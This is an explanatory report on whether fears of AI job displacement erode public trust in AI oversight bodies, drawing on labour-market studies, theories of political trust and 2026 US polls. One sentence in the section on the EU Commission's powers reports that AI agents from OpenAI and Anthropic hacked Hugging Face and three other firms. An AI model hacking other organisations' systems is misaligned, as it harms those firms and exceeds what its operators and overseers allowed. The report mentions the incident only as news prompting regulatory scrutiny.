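# Fear of Losing Work to AI and Public Trust in the Bodies That Oversee It

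## Job fears, oversight bodies and the meaning of legitimacy

Since about 2023, governments and AI companies have set up bodies and rules to prevent AI from causing serious harm. Over the same period, many people have come to believe that AI is taking human jobs or soon will. This belief may be reducing public trust in the oversight bodies, or the two developments may be unrelated.

For example, an illustrator expects image generators to take her commissions, and a call-center worker expects a chatbot to take his calls. Meanwhile, a government agency tests AI models to find out whether they could help someone make a weapon or break into a power grid. Do these workers come to distrust the agency?

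The illustrator and the call-center worker might come to distrust the agency over their work, even though it did not build the chatbot and has no say over who keeps a job or what an illustration sells for. People do not always blame whoever caused their grievances, and there are several ways they could come to resent an agency like this one. The first questions are what the two workers have lost, or think they have lost, and what it would mean for them to distrust anybody over it.

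Perceived displacement is the belief that AI is taking, or will take, people's work, whether or not employment data support it. Measured displacement is the loss of jobs or income to AI that shows up in those data. A call-center worker who fears for a job he still holds can have perceived displacement without measured displacement. The reverse can happen to a graduate whom a firm would have hired in 2021, who may never learn that software now does the work and may blame the rejection on bad luck.

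Creative displacement is the loss of income, commissions or recognition that writers, artists, musicians and performers suffer because of generative AI, including when companies train AI on their work. It needs its own name partly because some of the grievance is not about employment. An illustrator may keep every client and still object that a company used her portfolio to build a product that competes with her. Ordinary statistics also measure this loss poorly. The monthly household survey behind the US unemployment rate counts people as employed if they did at least an hour of paid work that week, so it doesn't distinguish a freelancer who has lost half her commissions from one who has lost none.

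### Who oversees AI

An oversight institution sets or checks limits on AI. The main kinds are regulators, public testing bodies and AI companies themselves, and they differ considerably in what they can do.

The European Commission, the European Union's executive arm, has legal powers to enforce parts of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, through its AI Office. Since August 2, 2026, these powers have covered companies that make general-purpose models, the large models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A company that is building a model in the most advanced class has to tell the Commission about it, and must assess and reduce the model's "systemic risks", meaning harms on a very large scale.

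If the Commission is not satisfied, it can demand documents, get access to a model to test it, and order a company to fix a problem. It can also fine the company up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law-firm bulletin WSGR Data Advisor (2026). It can restrict a model's sale in the EU and fine a company just for refusing to answer its questions, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models*.

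The first cases look close. On December 6, 2026 the Commission was still assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) that had hacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face and three other firms, and formal investigations could open that same month, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. Whether the AI Office has the people for this is another matter. The think tank Pour Demain judged its projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

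Very little of this concerns jobs. The code of practice that most of the big developers have signed names four risks they must always assess, and unemployment is not among them: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. The AI Act does have rules for software that employers use to hire, promote or dismiss people, which it classes as "high-risk", but lawmakers have delayed the rules for such systems until December 2, 2027 (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

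The UK AI Security Institute is a public testing body that the British government founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed in 2025. Its staff test advanced models, often before release, for abilities such as hacking or helping to make biological weapons, and they try to break the safeguards that companies put on the models. But the institute cannot fine a company or block a release, and it depends on companies agreeing to give it access. It can report its findings to the company, ministers and the public, so its influence depends largely on whether people believe those findings.

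Company self-governance covers the rules, boards, trusts and published safety frameworks that an AI company uses to restrain itself. One such framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, sets out which dangerous abilities the company will look for in its models and what protections it will put in place if it finds them. A company can hold back its own model faster than any regulator could, since it needs no legal procedure. But the company also writes the policy, judges whether it has kept to it, and can rewrite it.

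For the call-center worker, the company behind a safety framework may also be the one that sells the chatbot. In that case, distrusting the framework means distrusting the party he holds responsible. If he distrusts the UK institute on the same grounds, that is spillover, the spread of distrust from one institution or grievance to others that did not cause it. Either kind of distrust can produce the same low survey score, and researchers cannot tell which it is from a question about "the people overseeing AI."

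### Wanting rules and trusting the people who make them

Studies in this area measure at least four different attitudes, and readers (sometimes authors too) slide from one to another.

Demand for regulation is the wish for government to restrict or supervise AI. Trust is the expectation that an institution will act competently and in the public's interest. Legitimacy is the belief that an institution has the right to decide, and that people should obey it even when they dislike its decisions. Satisfaction with democracy is much broader. Pollsters usually ask people how satisfied they are with the way democracy works in their country, and the answers depend on the economy, scandals and whether the respondent's party won the last election.

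The illustrator can hold any mixture of these. Her demand for regulation may be high and her trust low if she wants a strict law against training AI on artists' work without permission but expects officials to write it badly or listen mostly to the companies. She may still think an elected parliament has the right to settle the matter and be ready to abide by a law that goes against her, which means she sees its authority as legitimate. She may also be content with democracy in general, or fed up with it for reasons unrelated to AI.

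The most common mistake is to treat demand for regulation as support for regulators. When a poll finds that most people want stricter rules on AI, some of them may want those rules because they trust nobody involved, including officials. Trust can also fall without a loss of legitimacy, since many people pay their taxes to a government they consider incompetent.

Which attitude matters most depends on the institution. The UK institute gives the public no orders, so it mainly needs people to believe its test results. The Commission issues binding decisions, so it needs companies and national governments to accept the ones they dislike. A skeptic of company self-governance may grant that a firm's safety staff are honest and able but still question a private firm's right to decide how much risk everyone else should bear, and better safety work would do little to answer that objection.

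Satisfaction with democracy is the weakest guide to attitudes toward AI oversight, but studies of automation and politics often use it because many years of data are available. If satisfaction falls in a region where robots replaced factory workers, that is evidence that job losses can lower people's opinion of government as a whole. It is only indirect evidence of how they view an AI testing institute that most of them have never heard of.

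### Fear and the job figures

*The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) gives the sharpest contrast between the belief that AI is taking jobs and what has happened to jobs. The paper was written for a conference of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a network of American economists. It surveyed about 25,000 US workers between December 2024 and March 2026 and compared their fears with data on vacancies and layoffs. On average, workers put their chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years at 20 percent, and those who used AI at work put it at 25 percent.

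To see whether AI was in fact costing people jobs, they compared occupations before and after the release of ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Each occupation has an exposure score, an estimate from earlier research of how many of its tasks a language model could help finish in half the time without loss of quality. If AI destroys jobs, vacancies should fall and layoffs should rise more in occupations with high scores than in those with low ones. In symbols, they estimated

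y(o,t) = α(o) + δ(t) + β · [D(o) × Post(t)] + ε(o,t)

Here y is the outcome for occupation o in month t, such as the number of job postings. α(o) accounts for lasting differences between occupations, and δ(t) accounts for changes that affected all of them in the same month, such as a rise in interest rates. D(o) is the exposure score, Post(t) is 1 from December 2022 onward and 0 before, and ε is the unexplained remainder. The number of interest is β, the extra change in exposed occupations after ChatGPT. The method assumes that without ChatGPT all occupations would have followed the same path.

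They found effects that they could not distinguish from zero. They converted exposure into the expected share of workers using AI. Where that share was ten percentage points higher, job postings fell by 2.7 percent more, with a standard error also of 2.7, and the monthly rate at which employed people became unemployed rose by 0.14 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.12. They estimate that the data rule out a relative fall in postings of more than about 8 percent and a rise in the monthly rate of entering unemployment of more than about 0.37 percentage points.

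That is enough to rule out a collapse, but not quite enough to say that nothing happened. The monthly rate is only about 1.1 percent, so a rise of 0.37 points would be an increase of a third, and people in those occupations would surely notice. In one version of the test, Hartley and colleagues did find a large and statistically significant fall in postings, of 11 percent. That version used an exposure score that Anthropic researchers had built largely from records of how people use AI. Hartley and colleagues put little weight on this result because firms may adopt AI fastest where they are already trying to cut labor costs, which seems a fair reason for caution.

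Timing is the bigger limitation. The postings data stop in February 2025 and the layoff data in late 2025. Hartley and colleagues did not ask all workers, including those who don't use AI, about losing their jobs until March 2026, and the question covered the next two years. Data from 2025 cannot show that a forecast for early 2028 is wrong. The paper leaves open whether workers are misreading the technology or noticing something that has not yet appeared in the statistics.

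Hartley and colleagues suggest that people's fear of losing work to AI comes from what they learn by using it. Within the same broad occupation and demographic group, ten more hours of AI use a week was associated with a fear of job loss 3.2 points higher. Of the more fearful half of users, 34 percent used AI for writing, compared with 49 percent of the less fearful half, while the more fearful were more likely to use it for programming, mathematics and technology design. Hartley and colleagues suggest that someone who drafts emails with AI feels helped, whereas someone who watches it do the central part of their job feels replaceable. Causation could also run the other way, since workers who are already worried may use AI more to keep up. But if this explanation is right, officials who cite low layoff figures are not addressing the fear, because these workers are reacting to what they have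 seen the software do.

Other figures are worse. The Burning Glass Institute, which studies the US labor market, and the group RAISE US estimated in November 2026 that the country had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than its 2005–2019 growth trend implied. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs, as Irwin and Brown (2026) reported in *1m+ missing jobs*.

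An estimate like this is only as reliable as its trend line. Hobijn and Sahin argued in *Missing Workers and Missing Jobs Since the Pandemic* that economists' similar post-pandemic counts of jobs "missing" from the earlier trend were inflated. The Burning Glass researchers themselves caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may account for part of the gap.

*Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a narrower count by Goldman Sachs economists, who found 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. They also think AI is holding down employment in graphic design and customer service. The count includes only cuts that a company announced and blamed on AI, so it leaves out hiring freezes and teams that shrink because nobody replaces the people who leave.

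The count of layoffs attributed to AI can also be too high, because some firms may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, a practice critics call "AI-washing". Rogelberg (2026), in *If AI is roiling the job market, the data isn’t showing it*, raised this suspicion in February after the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research center, found no sign of AI disruption in the job data. The count also varies widely. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas recorded 38,579 announced cuts attributed to AI in May 2026 and only 1,265 in October. A low monthly count may not mean much, since Goldman's research suggests that companies have tended to save automation layoffs for recessions, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*.

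According to Burning Glass, most of the 1.5 million missing jobs were lost through reduced hiring, which explains why layoffs in exposed occupations have barely changed. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found a similar pattern in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, which used payroll records covering between 3.5 and 5 million US employees a month through June 2026. They found no economy-wide displacement. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed occupations had fallen by about 11 percent since November 2022, while in less exposed ones it had grown by about 10 percent. Employment in the exposed group was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace. Older workers showed no comparable gap, and the shortfall came mainly from reduced hiring.

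Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they account for education, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and the pattern is stronger in their sample than in national surveys. Still, the gap has widened from 15 percent a year earlier, long after interest rates peaked, which counts against the most popular alternative explanation, that higher interest rates caused it.

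Hartley and colleagues looked at job postings, which might be expected to fall with hiring. But their figures combine junior and senior openings, so they could hide a shift from junior openings to other jobs. In *AI Adoption and Firms’ Job-Posting Behavior*, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco raise the possibility that postings for other work have so far offset any large losses in some occupations. The Burning Glass figures are consistent with this. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of postings was 3 to 8 percent below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026, while across the wider economy it hardly changed.

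A study that looks for distrust only among people who have lost jobs will miss graduates who can't find work, along with the much larger number of people who still have jobs and expect to lose them. A laid-off worker knows that he has lost something, and his company may have named AI as the reason, accurately or not. A graduate who sends out a hundred applications and hears nothing has no such explanation and no former employer to be angry with. She may blame AI, the economy or herself, and she has no way of finding out which is right.

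## How resentment over lost work could reach AI regulators

A call-center worker or illustrator who resents losing work to AI will resent an agency that tests AI models only if something connects the agency to the lost work. Research in politics, economics and psychology offers at least five possible connections, most of which scholars worked out without AI in mind. More than one may apply to the same person, but they imply different effects of rising job fears, so evidence can favor one over another.

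### Spillover from the political system

The simplest account is spillover. Someone who believes that AI is taking people's work, and that the government caused this or should have stopped it, thinks less of the government and, in time, of the whole political system. AI regulators are part of that system, so they lose this person's trust along with parliament and the tax office, even if the person has never heard of them.

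The hard step is from resentment of the government of the day to resentment of the whole system. The usual terms for describing it come from the political scientist David Easton's *A Re-assessment of the Concept of Political Support* (1975). Specific support is satisfaction with what the people in office do. Diffuse support is attachment to the institutions themselves, which lets people put up with decisions they dislike. A voter who has lost specific support can vote the government out and keep her faith in elections and courts, but one who has lost diffuse support expects the next government to be no better. Writing just after Watergate, Easton asked whether Americans were moving from distrust of one president or another to distrust of all presidents. He noted that the change in wording is small, but "the attitudinal leap can be traumatic for a system."

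Anger over a lost job starts as a loss of specific support, or satisfaction with how the political system performs. It has to become a loss of diffuse support, or attachment to the system itself, before it affects a testing agency, whose staff don't change with elections. *Dynamics of Political Support-Alienation* used a panel of West Germans, who were interviewed twice between 1974 and 1976, and found that attachment to the system did respond to satisfaction with its performance, although the relationship was complex. The results did not support the view that people form this attachment in childhood, in which case a layoff at forty should hardly weaken it. So dissatisfaction can reduce diffuse support, at least in a democracy that was then only 25 years old and may have had less goodwill to draw on than an older one.

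For resentment to reach regulators, people also have to blame the government for lost work. Easton pointed to earlier research on peasants who would rather blame fate or the weather than a distant ruler. A laid-off worker may blame his boss or himself. He may also blame trade and immigration, as some voters seem to do when machines take factory jobs.

Evidence is mixed on the last step, in which attitudes toward government in general carry over to the bodies that deal with AI. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, cites a study that found "trust transfer" between political leaders, local government and the AI systems that governments use. That study concerns trust in the state's own software, not in an agency that regulates AI used by others. By contrast, *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) reports that Danes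 trust their public institutions a great deal, yet their trust in AI is moderate and conditional, and government regulators face persistent skepticism in both countries. If trust in the state readily carried over to its AI regulators, one would expect to see it in Denmark. The Danish case doesn't rule out that distrust carries over, since a bad opinion of the state may harm a new agency even if a good opinion does little to help it.

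If spillover explains the distrust, faith in government generally should fall first, and trust should then fall about as much in bodies that have nothing to do with AI as in AI regulators. If fear of losing work lowered trust in the AI agency but not in the food safety agency, something other than spillover would have to explain it.

### Demand without trust

A worker who sees AI taking jobs may instead conclude that companies, left alone, will do whatever pays. Only the state has the power to restrain them, so he wants more regulation, even if he believes that the officials in charge are slow, ignorant or corrupt.

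The economists Aghion, Algan and colleagues (2010), in *Regulation and Distrust*, built a model to explain why people in badly governed countries so often want more government. In the model, each person can start a business or do routine work that adds nothing. A business earns its owner some amount between 0 and 1, and 1/2 on average. Some people are civic. The others are uncivic, and their businesses do damage, such as pollution or dangerous goods, worth e to everyone else, where e is greater than 1. Let α be the share of people who are civic. If society lets anyone open a business, its total output is

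A = 1/2 + αε − (1 − α)e

where ε is a very small bonus that civic owners earn. The last term is the damage.

Society can vote to regulate instead, but it has to draw its officials from the same population. Officials cannot tell a civic applicant from an uncivic one. The civic officials turn everybody down, to be safe, and the uncivic ones sell permits. The most profitable bribe turns out to be 1/2, which civic applicants refuse to pay and which only the more productive half of the uncivic applicants can afford. A business therefore opens only when an uncivic applicant meets an uncivic official, and output is

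R = ½(1 − α)²(3/4 − e)

Regulation works badly in this model, since every business that gets through is a harmful one, but it may still be better than open entry. With e at 1.5 and ε ignored, if nobody is civic, open entry gives an output of −1 and corrupt regulation gives −0.375, so people vote for regulation knowing that every official takes bribes. Aghion and colleagues describe this view as "Government is bad, but business is worse." People would prefer a complete ban on private business, which would bring output up to zero. If everybody is civic, open entry gives 0.5 and regulation gives 0, so nobody wants regulators. With these numbers, the vote switches to open entry when about 63 percent of people are civic.

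In the model, regulation also ends up justifying the distrust that led to it. It lets dishonest people collect bribes when they serve as officials, so parents have less reason to raise honest children. Society can settle into either of two states, one with trust and light regulation and the other with distrust and heavy regulation.

The data fit this fairly well overall. Across 57 countries, the share of people who say "you can't be too careful" in dealing with others accounts for about a third of the variation in how many steps it takes to open a business legally. The link holds after adjusting for income, education and population. It doesn't hold among poor countries, partly because several formerly communist countries combined high distrust with light regulation. Aghion and colleagues reply that those countries were still in transition and had not settled into either state. As evidence,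 they point to what happened between 1990 and 2000, when distrust of civil servants rose by 12.5 percentage points more in the formerly communist countries than in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Opposition to private ownership of business also grew more there, though this difference is only weakly significant.

Their evidence on individuals bears more directly on AI. The World Values Survey asks people in many countries to place themselves on a ten-point scale between individuals providing for themselves and the government taking more responsibility. People who had no confidence in major companies scored 0.20 points higher on the government side than other people in their country with similar incomes and education. People who distrusted others in general scored 0.16 higher, and those with no confidence in civil servants scored 0.03 higher, which is indistinguishable from zero.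 In a 2006 survey of formerly communist countries, people who distrusted the government were about three percentage points more likely to prefer a planned economy, which would give that government far more power. These effects are small, but a low opinion of officials did not reduce support for state control in either survey.

Lundgren and Tallberg's *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) provides data to check whether the argument holds for AI. Their December 2025 survey of 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US found strong support for regulating AI in every country. Trust in government made no difference to that support, which roughly fits the argument that people can want regulation without trusting government. Trust in technology firms made no difference either, which is a problem for the model because it attributes demand for regulation to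 distrust of business. Support was higher among people who saw AI as risky, much as earlier research found with nuclear power.

The two researchers also asked people to choose between pairs of imaginary proposals. A proposal was about three percentage points more likely to be chosen if government authorities, rather than technology firms, would write the rules. People clearly preferred government for AI in policing and warfare, but on average they showed no such preference for AI in the workplace, the subject closest to the call-center worker's grievance. In a 2023 survey of 24,000 people in 21 countries, cited in *Lost in Translation* (2025), respondents even preferred that the companies developing AI regulate it.

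Occupation made no difference to support for regulation in the seven-country survey. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that worry about jobs is therefore spread across occupations, but such worry may instead have little to do with wanting rules. The result doesn't show which explanation is right, because a person's occupation is a poor guide to how much they fear losing their job.

If this account is right, demand for regulation should rise with job fear while trust in regulators stays the same. The rise should be steepest among people who distrust companies. The spillover account gives no reason to expect demand to rise.

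### Being left out of the decision

The illustrator might have accepted a bad outcome from a process that included her. On this account, the damage comes from the way people lost their work or their rights in it. A company installs the chatbot without consulting the people who answer the calls, or copies a portfolio without asking. The government then writes its AI rules after hearing mostly from the industry. The people affected conclude that the authorities don't think they are worth listening to, and they stop feeling obliged to accept the authorities' decisions.

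The theory behind this is procedural justice, which the psychologist Tom Tyler developed through studies of police and courts. Tyler and Mentovich (2023), in *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, name four things people look for: a chance to give their side (voice), decisions based on facts and applied consistently (neutrality), polite treatment that respects their rights, and signs that the decision-maker means well. Authorities that provide these gain legitimacy, which for Tyler includes both trust in the authority and a sense of obligation to obey it.

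For his best-known study, he interviewed 1,575 Chicago residents about the police, the courts and their own obedience to the law, and questioned 804 of them again a year later. He also studied people who had called the police for help. The police did not solve the problem about 30 percent of the time, but callers judged them mainly on how fairly they had handled the request, and less on the result.

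*Lost in Translation* compares formal public consultations on AI in the United States, Colombia and Australia, and concludes in its subtitle that policymakers "are not really listening." The experts governments do listen to often work for the major AI suppliers or have ties to them. According to Tyler's theory, an illustrator who sent in a careful submission and never heard back has more reason to distrust the regulator than one who never knew about the consultation.

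A strong link between perceived fairness and acceptance may partly reflect whether people liked the result, since they tend to call a process fair when they do. In a series of Swedish experiments on policy decisions, such as whether schools should ban religious symbols, researchers varied both the procedure and the outcome. Getting the outcome they wanted raised people's acceptance about twice as much as a better procedure did. Tyler's evidence also comes mostly from people's dealings with individual officers or judges, whereas an AI law affects millions of people who never meet a regulator. Fair procedure may still build trust over many decisions, even if it reconciles few people to any particular one.

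How an authority treats people may also matter only when they regard it as their own. In an experiment at the University of California, Berkeley, a rude experimenter lowered students' self-esteem when he wore a Berkeley sweater but not when he wore a Stanford one. An artist who thinks of the AI Office in Brussels as somebody else's government might be equally unmoved by being ignored and by being politely invited.

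A test of this account would compare people who suffered the same loss but were treated differently. For example, it could compare two call centers that adopt the same chatbot and cut the same number of jobs, where only one lets its staff help decide how. If resentment over procedure lowers trust in regulators, that trust should hold up better among the staff who had a say, and better still where the government also gave workers a say in the rules.

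### Loss of standing

Some people lose status to AI. A painter spent twenty years learning to do something that others admired, and now a stranger can get a passable version by typing a sentence. She may earn what she did before, but the skill no longer sets her apart. She loses trust in officials who discuss AI in terms of productivity or weapons because they seem not to have noticed her loss.

The research behind this account is about voting. Gidron and Hall (2017), in *The Politics of Social Status*, asked why support for the populist right had grown across rich democracies, especially among working-class men. They argue that the immediate cause is status anxiety, and that economic and cultural changes combine to produce it, so they don't choose between the usual rival explanations of lost income and changing values. Equitable Growth's *Threats to social status and support for far right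 political parties* adds that the core supporters are people who think they have something to lose, not necessarily those who see themselves at the bottom.

If that holds for AI, an established illustrator would be angrier than a beginner who has never sold a picture, even though the beginner's prospects may be worse. Job losses among writers and artists would also matter more politically than the money involved suggests, because these workers put so much of themselves into their work. A call-center worker who is good at calming furious customers can also take pride in that skill, and can mind very much when his employer decides that a machine is good enough.

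Voting is weak evidence of how people view AI oversight. A vote for a populist party may express contempt for the whole establishment, in which case resentment would reach AI regulators by spillover, though from a different starting point. It may also express a wish for someone to defend people like the voter, which a regulator could conceivably do.

How artists respond to payment best distinguishes this account from the others. A fair licensing payment should settle much of the grievance if it is about income, but if it is about standing, artists who are paid without getting credit or a right to refuse will stay angry, and some would choose credit and the right to refuse over the payment.

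### Distrust first

In all four accounts so far, fear for jobs shapes attitudes to institutions, but distrust of institutions could instead cause the fear. A woman who already thinks that politicians look after the rich may hear that AI is coming and conclude that workers will suffer because nobody in power will protect them. Someone who dislikes the governing party may expect the worst when a minister praises AI.

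Fear of losing work and distrust of government could also share a cause. Someone whose town has declined for thirty years may distrust the government and expect the next technology to go badly too, without either belief having led to the other. In that case, a single survey would still find that fearful people are less trusting, just as it would under spillover, but reassuring them about their jobs would not increase their trust.

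Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, review studies from southern Europe and Latin America that found fears of losing jobs to AI were especially sharp where trust is low and people see new technology as imposed on them. This pattern could arise because distrust makes people more fearful, but it could also arise because resentment over lost work spills over onto regulators.

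Cremaschi and colleagues used a telephone survey of 1,506 people that the German government commissioned in June 2023. They fitted a Bayesian network, a diagram of arrows in which each answer depends on the answers that point to it. Whether people wanted legal requirements for AI depended strongly on whether they thought the EU's planned rules were adequate and on how they meant to vote. Politics and views on AI regulation therefore go together, but the analysis can't show which came first. The researchers decided in advance that no arrow could run into age, education or voting intention, so the network could never show a worry about AI changing a vote, whatever the data looked like.

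Hartley and colleagues found that workers who spend more hours using AI fear more for their jobs. Distrust of politicians doesn't obviously explain this pattern, which counts against the idea that the fear is only distrust in another form.

A change of government would be a good test of whether party loyalty drives job fears. If it does, supporters of the losing side should become more worried about AI in the months after an election, and supporters of the winning side less worried, even though the technology hasn't changed. If party loyalty is the cause, raising people's fears in an experiment should also have no effect on their trust in regulators.

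### Predictions for demand, trust and participation

The table shows what each account implies will happen as more people come to believe that AI is taking work. Participation means acts such as voting, answering public consultations and complaining to a regulator.

| Account | Demand for AI regulation | Trust in AI regulators | Participation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spillover | Flat, or lower as people give up on government | Falls, along with trust in unrelated public bodies | Falls, or turns into protest votes |
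| Demand without trust | Rises, most among people who distrust companies | Stays about where it was, often low | Rises, in favor of stricter rules |
| Unfair procedure | Rises for rules that give workers a say | Falls mainly among people whom nobody consulted | High where the invitation is real, low after people feel ignored |
| Loss of standing | Rises for credit, consent and protection of human work | Falls even where incomes hold up; payment alone doesn't restore it | Rises through professional groups, or turns into protest votes |
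| Distrust first | Follows party and ideology | Doesn't respond to job fear; shifts when the government changes | Follows party loyalty |

Suppose the call-center worker's firm replaces his team with a chatbot in March. A pollster questions him in February and again in September, and he answers on a scale from 1 to 7. In February he rates his trust in the national government and the AI testing agency at 4, and in the food safety agency at 5. He rates his agreement that AI needs strict rules at 5.

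Under spillover, he spends the summer trying to reach the job center by phone and decides that the government has abandoned him. By September he thinks any other government would have done the same. He now rates his trust in the government at 2, the AI agency at 3 and the food safety agency at 4. He still rates his support for strict rules at 5, but without much conviction, because he doesn't see the point of more laws from people he distrusts. A decent new job or a job center that answered his calls might restore his trust, but a first-rate report from the AI agency wouldn't, because he wouldn't read it.

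Under demand without trust, he roughly estimates that, without rules, eight firms in ten would treat their staff as his did. He expects regulators to fail three times out of four, but he still wants them because they would stop perhaps a quarter of those firms, reducing the number from eight to six. In September his trust in the government and both agencies is the same as in February, his trust in companies has collapsed, and he answers 7 on the question about strict rules.

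A man who resents losing work to AI might want strict rules from officials he thinks little of, or he might have given up on the system. A poll that asked only about strict rules would count him as a supporter either way. If the government opened a consultation on chatbots in customer service, he would send an angry response in the first case and ignore the consultation in the second.

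## Polls and surveys on AI, jobs and trust in oversight

American pollsters asked about AI, jobs and the government many times in 2026. Most Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, and most doubt that the government will keep AI under control. Very few of the polls can show that the same people hold both beliefs, let alone that the first causes the second.

### What the 2026 polls asked

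The largest poll was by Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude AI models. It paid the polling firm YouGov to question 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over online in November and December 2025. Respondents rated how much each of 20 possible harms from AI worried them, and job loss ranked first in every state. Anthropic reported that 64 percent were worried about job loss, but this includes people who were only somewhat worried, because it counted anyone who chose 2 or higher on a five-point scale.

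Only 15 percent of the same YouGov respondents trusted AI companies to make decisions about AI, the lowest figure for any institution listed. Trust was 19 percent for state and local government, 20 percent each for the federal government and international bodies, and 43 percent for independent experts. These results are unfavorable to AI companies, although a company that sells AI has reasons to prefer some poll results to others. Other pollsters have found similar levels of concern about jobs.

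Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan organization funded mostly by the Pew Charitable Trusts, asked about AI and jobs and about trust in AI oversight in separate surveys. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports the February survey of 5,119 adults, which included a question about confidence in the government to regulate AI. Pew asked 3,488 adults the question about jobs in late June, and the results are in *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026).

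CBS News (2026) also hired YouGov, which surveyed 2,064 adults about both subjects between May 13 and 15. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the university's own telephone poll of 1,397 adults in March. *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) is based on Gallup's research with Bentley University, a business school. The Associated Press runs a polling center with NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reported the results of the center's latest AI poll in October.

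| Poll | When | Jobs | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Nov–Dec 2025 | 64% worry about job loss | 20% trust the federal government to make decisions about AI; 15% trust AI companies |
| Pew, in Gottfried and colleagues | Feb 2026 | – | 67% have little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively |
| Quinnipiac University | Mar 2026 | 70% expect fewer job opportunities | 74% think the government is not doing enough to regulate AI |
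| CBS News | May 2026 | 65% expect fewer jobs | 67% think government policy will not make sure people use AI appropriately |
| Pew Research Center | June 2026 | 71% expect fewer jobs within 20 years | – |
| Gallup | 2026 | 79% expect fewer jobs within 10 years | 27% trust businesses to use AI responsibly |
| AP-NORC, in Fortune | Oct 2026 | – | About 80% think it highly important that the government protect workers |

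The questions in the last column measure different things. Pew asked about competence, which is only part of trust. CBS asked people to predict what policy will achieve, so someone who admires the officials but expects Congress to give them no powers would give the same answer as someone who thinks they are corrupt. Quinnipiac and AP-NORC measured demand for regulation. Anthropic asked whom people trust to decide, which comes closer to measuring legitimacy.

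None of these questions names a particular agency. A testing body like the UK AI Security Institute is part of the government, but its staff are experts. Ratings for government and experts differed by 23 points in Anthropic's poll, so the institute's rating could depend heavily on which of the two people had in mind.

Far fewer people are worried about their own jobs than about jobs in general. In Quinnipiac's poll, 30 percent of employed adults were concerned that AI might make their job obsolete, up from 21 percent a year earlier. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports 41 percent, but its question also covered cuts in hours. The center, part of the University of Pennsylvania, funded that survey of 1,330 adults. If resentment requires a personal loss, or the expectation of one, the figures for jobs in general overstate how many people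 could feel it.

Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in rural Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern about AI was the loss of jobs, including his own, and added, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." He sounds more resigned than angry with a regulator, though a single interview is weak evidence.

### Why two majorities do not show a link

Suppose Pew had put both of its questions to the same 100 people. Of these, 71 expect fewer jobs and 67 doubt that the government can regulate AI. The two groups add up to 138, so at least 38 people must belong to both. At most 67 can, because only 67 people doubt the government. In general, if a share *a* holds one belief and a share *b* holds another, then

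max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ share holding both ≤ min(a, b)

If the two beliefs are unrelated, doubters are as likely as anyone else to expect fewer jobs. The share of people holding both is then the product of the two shares, 0.71 × 0.67, or about 48 percent.

| | Hold both beliefs | Only expect fewer jobs | Only doubt the government | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest possible overlap | 38 | 33 | 29 | 0 |
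| Beliefs unrelated | 48 | 23 | 19 | 10 |
| Largest possible overlap | 67 | 4 | 0 | 29 |

All three rows give the same two headline figures. With the smallest overlap, people who expect job losses are less likely to doubt the government. In every 100 people, 38 of the 71 who expect losses doubt it, compared with all 29 of the others. With the largest overlap, 67 of the 71 doubt it and none of the others do. Even with no link, nearly half the country would hold both beliefs, so it would be easy to find worried workers who distrust the government and conclude that one belief had led to the other.

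Distinguishing these cases requires each person's answers to both questions. Pew drew both samples from the same standing panel, so it could perhaps match people who took part in both surveys, though their answers would be four months apart.

### The poll that connects the two beliefs

For CBS, YouGov asked the same people about AI's effect on jobs and about government policy on AI. According to CBS News' *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026), those who doubted government policy were "especially likely" to expect AI to cost jobs. The share holding both views must therefore be larger than the 44 percent expected if the views were unrelated. Of these polls, this one gives the most direct evidence that expecting job losses and doubting oversight go together.

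The size of the link is unclear, because CBS's published tables break down each answer by party, age and other traits but not by the other answer. They do show that the groups most pessimistic about jobs tend to be the most doubtful about policy:

| Group | Expect fewer jobs | Doubt government policy on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 74% | 80% |
| Independents | 68% | 76% |
| Republicans | 56% | 47% |
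| Under 30 | 57% | 61% |
| 30–44 | 65% | 69% |
| 45–64 | 70% | 73% |
| 65 and over | 66% | 64% |

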